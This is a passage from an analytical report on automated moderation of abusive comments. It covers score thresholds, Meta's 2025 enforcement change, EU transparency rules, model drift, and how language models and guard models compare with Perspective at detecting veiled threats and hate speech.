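A low threshold gives reviewers extra comments to read, most of them harmless. A high threshold gives them less to read, but a larger share of it is abuse, and long exposure to such material can cause lasting psychological harm. The New York Times tool Moderator reduces the strain by letting staff handle low-scoring comments in bulk. One of Rieder and Skop's interviewees said this relieved moderators of the feeling that something awful might appear at any second.

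Researchers who use a high threshold undercount abuse. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) tested every attribute at thresholds from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, against labels for 16,000 Reddit comments. The researchers chose SEVERE_TOXICITY above 0.9 to get high precision and acknowledged that this would underestimate the total. The underestimate could be enormous, because recall on SEVERE_TOXICITY in the 2023 test was only 2% at 0.5, and it can't be higher at 0.9.

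The choice of threshold can also affect when abuse seems to occur. Among 3,700 tweets to the candidate Ivan Lewis, Vidgen and colleagues found two with scores above 0.8 and ten above 0.7, and the timing of the apparent attacks differed between the two thresholds. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, a threshold of 0.8 produced much the same timeline as calibrated probabilities. Researchers with small samples can avoid a threshold by adding up the calibrated probabilities. Fifty tweets that each have a 0.2 chance of being toxic count as ten toxic tweets, even though none would pass a threshold of 0.5.

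### Meta's change in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would set a much higher confidence threshold for its systems to remove a post. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that Meta would usually wait for a user to report less serious violations and would focus its automated searches on illegal and severe material such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. He estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 had been mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged that the company would catch less of the harmful material as a result.

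In terms of the cost rule, Meta raised *F* relative to *M* for ordinary abuse and kept *M* high for the most serious kinds. Using different thresholds for different harms is sound in principle. The dispute is mainly about which harms Meta treated as less serious, a group that includes much bullying and hate speech.

In its enforcement report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about 50% from the previous quarter. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the increases partly to a rise in violating posts and, for graphic content, partly to its effort to reduce mistakes.

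A company that removes less also makes fewer wrongful removals, so halving the mistakes doesn't mean that removals became twice as accurate. WIRED reported that Meta's removals worldwide fell by about a third, from nearly 2.4 billion to 1.6 billion. If American removals fell by the same proportion, the share of removals that were wrong fell by only about a quarter. Spam makes up much of these totals, so they are weak evidence about abuse. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Meta put the precision of its removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Kaplan's estimate for December 2024 implies 80% to 90%, so the improvement may have been modest.

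Defenders of the change can point to the people whose posts Meta had wrongly removed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, at first welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation had made many mistakes, some of which suppressed LGBTQ+ content. It then criticised the company for loosening its hate speech rules at the same time, which allowed more attacks on LGBTQ+ people. Measured bullying also rose only slightly, which is evidence against predictions of a large, immediate increase in abuse.

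Critics answer that the measurements leave out some of the harm. Posts that Meta's new rules allow no longer count as violations, however much they hurt their targets. A threat that only one person reads barely changes a percentage of views. Relying on reports also shifts work to the targets, who have to see the abuse before anyone acts on it. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, criticised the company in April 2025 for announcing the changes hastily. It asked Meta to examine whether less automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in crisis.

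Meta's reports can't settle the argument, because the company changed its thresholds, its rules and its reliance on user reports at the same time. Meta's reports also don't include recall, so outsiders can't tell what share of the abuse the company still catches.

### What European law makes platforms publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year, though most small companies are exempt. Under Article 15, a service that uses automated moderation must explain what its tools are for, provide "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", and describe its safeguards. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. That breakdown could reveal problems like those Perspective has with German.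 Since July 2025, services have had to collect their data in a standard format.

The Act doesn't define the rate of error, and the most convenient measure is the share of automated removals that the platform later reverses. Meta used such a rate in its early reports. This reversal rate can be much lower than the true share of wrong removals. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and 30 of the writers appeal successfully, the reversal rate is 3%, although 15% of the removals were wrong.

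A reversal rate also doesn't count misses. On ThreatCore, about 4% of Perspective's flags were wrong, but it missed 86% of the threats. A platform with those results could report a 4% error rate and look accurate. Hartmann and colleagues note that the Digital Services Act and similar laws assume someone can measure harmful content, while platforms have been cutting moderation staff and researchers' access to data.

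### Retraining moves the threshold

A carefully chosen threshold stops being right when the vendor replaces the model. Vidgen and colleagues understood that Jigsaw calibrated each new version mainly to keep 0.8 a useful cut-off, but the scores still changed considerably.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, more than two years after the first scoring. According to their table, the number of toxic openings fell from 21,744 to 11,676. That is a fall of 46%, slightly less than the 49% they report.

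The change was larger at the top of the scale. Gehman and colleagues had chosen 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the score range. After rescoring, only 5,228 scored 0.75 or above, a fall of 79%. Choosing sentences by their old scores explains some of that fall, but it should also have raised some of the lowest scores. Instead, the bottom quarter grew from 25,000 sentences to 48,600.

THREAT scores moved the most. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the distance between the old and new distributions, which is roughly how far scores have to move on average to turn one into the other. It was 0.19 for THREAT, 0.15 for SEVERE_TOXICITY and 0.10 for TOXICITY. A separate threshold for threats therefore needs checking more often than the others.

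Drift also affects comparisons between language models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output from 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. The share of output rated toxic changed for 13 of them, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but told users it couldn't notify them of every one.

A new version of the model may give lower scores but rank comments better, in which case it only needs a lower threshold. A site can check this by keeping a few hundred labelled comments as a control set and rescoring them regularly. If the scores shift, the site fits a new curve and moves the threshold to the score that now matches its minimum probability. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a similar control set for benchmarks and advise researchers to record the date of scoring and rescore old texts before comparing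 results.

Sites that move to other services will have the same problem. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name that always points to the latest version, so the model can change without the customer doing anything. A site leaving Perspective also can't reuse its old threshold, because a threshold of 0.8 on another service may flag ten times as many comments or almost none. Until December 31, 2026, the site can still score the same labelled comments with both services and compare how many threats and harmless comments each one flags.

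## Do language models catch what the older scorers miss?

The best-balanced language model that Bruni and colleagues ran on ThreatCore recognised 78% of the veiled threats, compared with 0.5% for Perspective. It also labelled 34% of the non-threats as threats, compared with 0.7% for Perspective. Language models can therefore detect veiled threats that Perspective misses, but a site that uses them may have to review many harmless texts as well.

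### A written policy in place of fixed labels

A site that moderates with a language model sends it a prompt containing a written policy and the text to judge. The model replies with a label, such as "threat" or "not a threat", or with a rating. Kumar and colleagues, for example, gave each model Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and asked for a rating from 1 to 10 with an explanation. The site can change what counts as toxic by editing a sentence in the policy, whereas Jigsaw had to collect new labels and retrain Perspective. The site can also add to the prompt the earlier comments in a thread, or a note about the writer and the target, none of which Perspective could use.

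OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, and many sites may consider it as a replacement for Perspective, but it does not accept a custom policy. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, it returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 fixed categories. The two that cover threats are for harassment and hate that also include "violence or serious harm" towards the target. Customers can set their own score thresholds but can't add or rewrite categories.

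Several companies also publish guard models, which are language models trained to check text for safety. Most are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them on their own computers.

| System | Maker | What it returns | Accepts a custom policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation endpoint | OpenAI | A flag and a score for 13 categories | No |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Yes-or-no answers about harm and refusal | No |
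| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | "Safe" or "unsafe", with a hazard category | Yes |
| ShieldGemma | Google | The probability that the text breaks the policy | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | A verdict with its reasoning | Yes |

ShieldGemma computes its probability by comparing how likely the model is to answer "Yes" and "No" when asked whether the text breaks the policy. A site can set a threshold on that number, as with Perspective.

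A model that can be given a policy may still not follow it closely. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. For each post, at least five people from the relevant community had judged whether the slur was reclaimed, assuming that the writer belonged to that community. The researchers compared a plain prompt with one that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. The definitions affected only the systems that had their policy in the prompt, and changed those systems' explanations more than their decisions. No system agreed reliably with the community's judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities.

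The models in that audit date from 2024. Its results for OpenAI's endpoint are also doubtful, because Chance and Chang say the endpoint writes explanations, whereas OpenAI's documentation lists only flags and scores.

### GPT-4 and the wording of the prompt

In 2023, Kumar and colleagues tested the language models and Perspective on the same 10,000 comments. A site can flag every comment that a model rates at or above a chosen value. The false positive rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

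| Tool and threshold | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, 0.9 | 92% | 5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4, rating of 10 | 94% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Perspective, 0.7 | 76% | 27% | 9% |
| GPT-4, rating of 9 | 93% | 27% | 2% |
| Perspective, 0.5 | 68% | 61% | 29% |
| GPT-4, rating of 7 | 77% | 68% | 20% |
| GPT-4, rating of 5 | 71% | 78% | 32% |

At a rating of 9, GPT-4 caught as many toxic comments as Perspective did at a threshold of 0.7, with about 100 false alarms instead of 430. GPT-4 ranked the comments better, since no change of threshold could have given Perspective the same result. But at its strictest rating GPT-4 was still too conservative, missing three quarters of the toxic comments.

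Ratings from 1 to 10 also give a site less control than they seem to. Raising GPT-4's threshold from 8 to 9 cut recall from 52% to 27%, with no setting in between, and raising it from 9 to 10 changed almost nothing. GPT-3.5's results were identical at 9 and 10, apparently because it almost never gave a 9.

The wording of the prompt had an even larger effect. On a sample of 1,000 comments, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 69% and a recall of 84%. When the researchers removed the definition of toxicity from the prompt, precision rose to 85% and recall fell to 13%. The model had caught about 420 toxic comments with 190 false alarms, and now it caught 65 with 11 false alarms. Deleting that one sentence had the effect of a much higher threshold, but it made the model miss more toxic comments for similar precision. With the definition in place, GPT-3.5's strictest rating had a precision of 88% and caught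 34% of the toxic comments. Asking the model to reason step by step made almost no difference.

Two raters then read 200 of GPT-4's mistakes. Among the 100 toxic comments it had missed, the most common reason was the lack of a direct insult or threat (45% in the study's table, but 27% in its text). GPT-4 had treated another 23% as sarcasm or humour and 22% as opinions. Swear words, slurs or stereotypes caused 34% of the 100 false alarms, in which GPT-4 had flagged comments that the original raters had found harmless. GPT-4 shares Perspective's two weaknesses, in a milder form. In 28% of the false alarms, the two raters thought GPT-4 was right.

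The Reddit part of the study tested whether context helps. The researchers took 4,131 comments that GPT-3.5 had misjudged and asked it to judge them again, this time with the comment each one replied to. This corrected 40% of the false alarms but only 6% of the misses. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the researchers did not retest the comments GPT-3.5 had judged correctly, and context could have made some of those judgments wrong. Recognizing a veiled threat also often takes more context than one earlier comment. To see the threat in the builder's message about the library car park, a moderator would need to know about four angry messages and a planning vote.

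### Veiled threats on ThreatCore

Bruni and colleagues asked each language model to sort ThreatCore's texts into explicit threats, veiled threats and non-threats. Their results count a veiled threat labeled explicit as an error, although a site would still have caught it. A site mainly needs to know how many threats the model labels as non-threats, which can be calculated from the published rates for non-threats.

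OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss:20b cleared about 960 of the dataset's 12,470 threats, or 8%. It also cleared 65.8% of the roughly 9,300 non-threats, or about 6,120. Those made up 86.4% of everything it cleared, so the total was about 7,080, and the remaining 960 were threats. The table gives the same calculation for the other models.

| Model | Veiled threats labelled as veiled | Threats of both kinds cleared as harmless | Non-threats labelled as threats |
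|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 90% | 2% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 | 89% | 2% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 4.5% | 44% |
| gpt-oss:20b | 78% | 8% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 74% | 11% | 52% |
| Grok-3 | 61% | 24% | 17% |
| Phi-4 | 46% | about 7% | 14% |
| Perspective, THREAT at 0.7 | does not distinguish | 86% | 0.7% |

ModernBERT, a small classifier that needs no training examples for a new task, caught nearly every threat because it flagged nearly every text. It cleared only 9% of the non-threats, so its flags were almost useless for identifying threats. Llama 3.3 also flagged too many non-threats, but to a lesser extent.

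The most balanced model was gpt-oss:20b, with a recall of 77% on explicit threats and 78% on veiled ones. Its macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three classes, was 0.721, the highest for a model working from the text alone. (The paper gives ModernBERT a macro-F1 of 0.502, but its three class scores average 0.353, so the printed figure is probably a mistake.)

Phi-4, a Microsoft model, labelled fewer than half of the veiled threats correctly, but it labelled only about 7% of all threats as non-threatening, so it must have labelled many veiled threats as explicit. If so, it separated threats from other texts better than gpt-oss:20b did, with fewer misses and fewer than half as many false alarms. This estimate is less certain than the others because Phi-4's published rates imply about 1,200 more labels than there were texts, while the totals for the other models match almost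 exactly.

All of these figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried five prompts for each model and reported the best result. Grok-3 might have had a further advantage because it wrote the machine-generated veiled threats, but it recognised fewer of them than most of the other models did.

On a real site, false alarms would far outnumber correct flags. If one text in 400 were a threat, and gpt-oss:20b made errors at the same rates as on ThreatCore, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Even if it wrongly flagged ordinary conversation only a tenth as often, only about 6% would be correct. A newspaper that already reads every comment could use such a model to decide what to read first, but no site could safely delete comments based on its flags alone.

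### Marking who does what to whom

Bruni and colleagues also tried to make the harmful act easier to spot. A model first identified the actor, the action and the victim in each text. In "He needs to be tortured", the action is torture, the victim is "he", and the writer names no actor. The model then received this information with the text and chose one of the three classes.

Phi-4 gained the most. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.663 to 0.773, the best result in the study, and the share of veiled threats it labelled correctly rose from 46% to 91%. But gpt-oss:20b's macro-F1 fell slightly, from 0.721 to 0.687.

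Phi-4's gain is also less useful to a site than it appears. Although the model got better at telling veiled threats from explicit ones, it apparently got worse at telling threats from non-threats. Its false alarms rose from 14% to 21% of non-threats, and the share of threats it cleared as non-threats seems to have risen from about 7% to 12%. Qwen 2.5 improved on both of these measures, which are the ones that matter to a moderator. Its false alarms fell from 52% to about 43%, and the share of threats it cleared fell from 11% to 7%.

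The models still made some errors with the extra step. Without it, they had labelled "lock her up!!" a threat, and with it they still mistook a demand to arrest and remove a politician for a veiled threat. The researchers could not try the method on GPT-4o-mini or Grok-3 because they used both through Microsoft's Azure service, whose safety filters blocked the models from writing down the violent act. A site that relies on a hosted model could have the same problem with the messages it most needs to check.

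### German newspaper comments

Weber and colleagues also ran GPT-4o and OpenAI's endpoint on the German reader comments they used to test Perspective. They gave GPT-4o the dataset's definition of hate speech with zero, one or four examples. The table uses the original labels because the later review of the labels favoured GPT-4o.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
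| Perspective, 0.8 | 86% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Perspective, 0.5 | 59% | 28% | 5% |
| Perspective, 0.38 | 45% | 47% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 52% | 68% | 16% |
| GPT-4o, one example | 47% | 77% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 51% | 69% | 17% |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 38% | 70% | 30% |
| BERT model trained on similar comments | 33% | 85% | 46% |

The fairest comparison is between tools with similar false-alarm rates. GPT-4o without examples caught 68% of the hate speech and wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless comments, while Perspective at a threshold of 0.38 caught 47% and wrongly flagged 15%. Some of GPT-4o's advantage comes from its prompt, which described what the annotators were looking for, whereas Perspective and the endpoint used their makers' definitions.

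OpenAI's endpoint caught about as much as GPT-4o but raised nearly twice as many false alarms. Weber and colleagues used only its yes-or-no flag, so a stricter threshold on its scores might have suited these comments better. They also tested the version available in June 2024, and OpenAI reports in *omni moderation information for developers* that a later version is more accurate across forty languages.

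GPT-4o, when given one example, reached 95% recall on the revised labels, but the bias in the review makes that figure hard to trust.

### Threats to American officials

Researchers have begun to use language models to count threats. In *Tick tock traitor*, a study for the extremism research group ISD, Doctor, Keneally and Zoschak (2026) measured violent rhetoric against 26 American officials. They searched several platforms for posts from October 2021 to September 2025 that mentioned an official near a violent keyword, and drew a random sample of 800,000 from about 16 million results. GPT-4o-mini removed the unrelated posts, and GPT-4o judged the rest by stricter criteria. This left about 12,500 posts, of which about 8,500 targeted one of the officials. By this count, violent rhetoric rose by 241% between the first and last years of the study.

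To check the method, the team labelled 700 posts by hand and reported an F1 of 0.80, with two false positives and two false negatives. These figures are enough to recover the number of threats in the check. If the models correctly flagged *t* posts, then:

F1 = 2*t* ÷ (2*t* + 2 + 2) = 0.80

The solution is *t* = 8, so the 700 posts contained only ten real cases of violent rhetoric, and the models found eight of them. They flagged ten posts in total, so precision and recall were both 80%.

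Each of these percentages is based on only ten cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Between roughly 5,500 and 12,200 of the 12,500 flagged posts could be genuine. The rise over time is more reliable than the total, as long as the models' error rates stayed about the same from year to year. Labelling a few hundred of the flagged posts would have given a much tighter estimate of precision with little extra work, though estimating recall would still have required a large sample of unflagged posts.

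The check also provides little evidence about veiled threats. The team's definition included them, but the study used only posts that contained a violent keyword. Doctor and colleagues acknowledge that the search probably missed coded language and euphemisms. The team did not test GPT-4o on posts the search left out, so the 80% recall does not count them as misses.

### Newer models

There is less evidence on models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. For their 2026 study of hate speech on Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on their representative sample of tweets, and it reached high recall only with very low precision. Small general-purpose models had already done worse than Perspective on HateDay, and this result suggests that even a much stronger model struggles with precision when hate speech is rare. GPT-5.1 also gave each tweet only a yes or no, so moderators couldn't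 use its answers to decide which flagged tweets to read first.

*ThinkingGuard* (2026) reports a more favourable result for language models in a test of hidden dangers in pictures and text, where each example combines elements that look harmless on their own. GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had average scores between 0.64 and 0.68, while specialised tools, including OpenAI's endpoint, scored below 0.25. Recognising these dangers takes a similar kind of inference to recognising veiled threats, although the dangers themselves are not threats.

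OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, its guard model for custom policies, in October 2025. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model had to apply several policies to a text at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right for every policy. The smaller version was right for 43.6% of the texts. The model it is based on, gpt-oss:20b, scored 32.1%, and the much larger GPT-5-thinking scored 43.2%. The low numbers partly reflect the strict scoring. If a model were right 90% of the time on each of seven policies and its errors were independent, it would get all seven right for only 48% of texts.

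Training for moderation therefore seems to help, and gpt-oss:20b was already the most balanced model on ThreatCore. It is unclear whether its moderation version, gpt-oss-safeguard, would do better there, because OpenAI did not report results for threats separately. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, according to OpenAI, but very few such labels exist for veiled threats.

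### Cost, speed and version changes

In the 2023 test, GPT-4 took about two days to rate 10,000 comments and cost $154. GPT-3.5 took less than a day and cost $50. Perspective was free and returned a score in a tenth of a second. At GPT-4's price, a newspaper with 11,000 comments a day would have paid about $170 a day, and rating the 500 million daily requests that Perspective once handled would have cost $7.7 million a day. These are 2023 prices, and the GPT models' times depended on how busy the services were.

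Open-weight models replace the fee per comment with the cost of hardware. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, and the smaller version is faster. But OpenAI describes these models as too slow, and too heavy in their use of computing power, to run easily on everything a platform publishes. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select which texts a similar internal model examines, and sometimes runs that model only after letting a text through.

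A site that copies this arrangement has to set a low threshold for the classifier, because the language model can't catch threats that the classifier has already discarded. If the first step had filtered ThreatCore using Perspective's THREAT score with a threshold of 0.7, even a perfect language model would have caught only 0.5% of the veiled threats. But a lower threshold sends more texts to the expensive model, which reduces the savings.

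Language models also change between versions, as Perspective did. Kumar and colleagues repeated their Reddit test with the same prompts and comments but switched from the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to the June version. Median recall fell from 63% to 40%, while precision rose from 75% to 83%. A site using that model would have started missing far more violations without changing anything itself.

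In the German study, GPT-4o, like Perspective, made different decisions in the tests before and after the label review. With four examples, it flagged about 447 comments in the first round and about 643 in the second. Without examples, its flags fell from about 430 to just under 400. Weber and colleagues identify the model version by date and report no change to the prompts, so the cause is unclear. Repeated runs differed by only a few flags in the first round and by up to 18 in the second.

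Customers of OpenAI's endpoint can request a dated version, such as the September 2024 version listed in OpenAI's *Moderations*, instead of always getting the latest. This keeps scores comparable for as long as OpenAI offers that version. A downloaded guard model gives more protection, since nobody else can alter or withdraw the site's copy. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that prompts are "versioned no more carefully than models were". A site that wants stable results also has to save the exact wording of its policy and repeat its tests whenever someone edits the policy.
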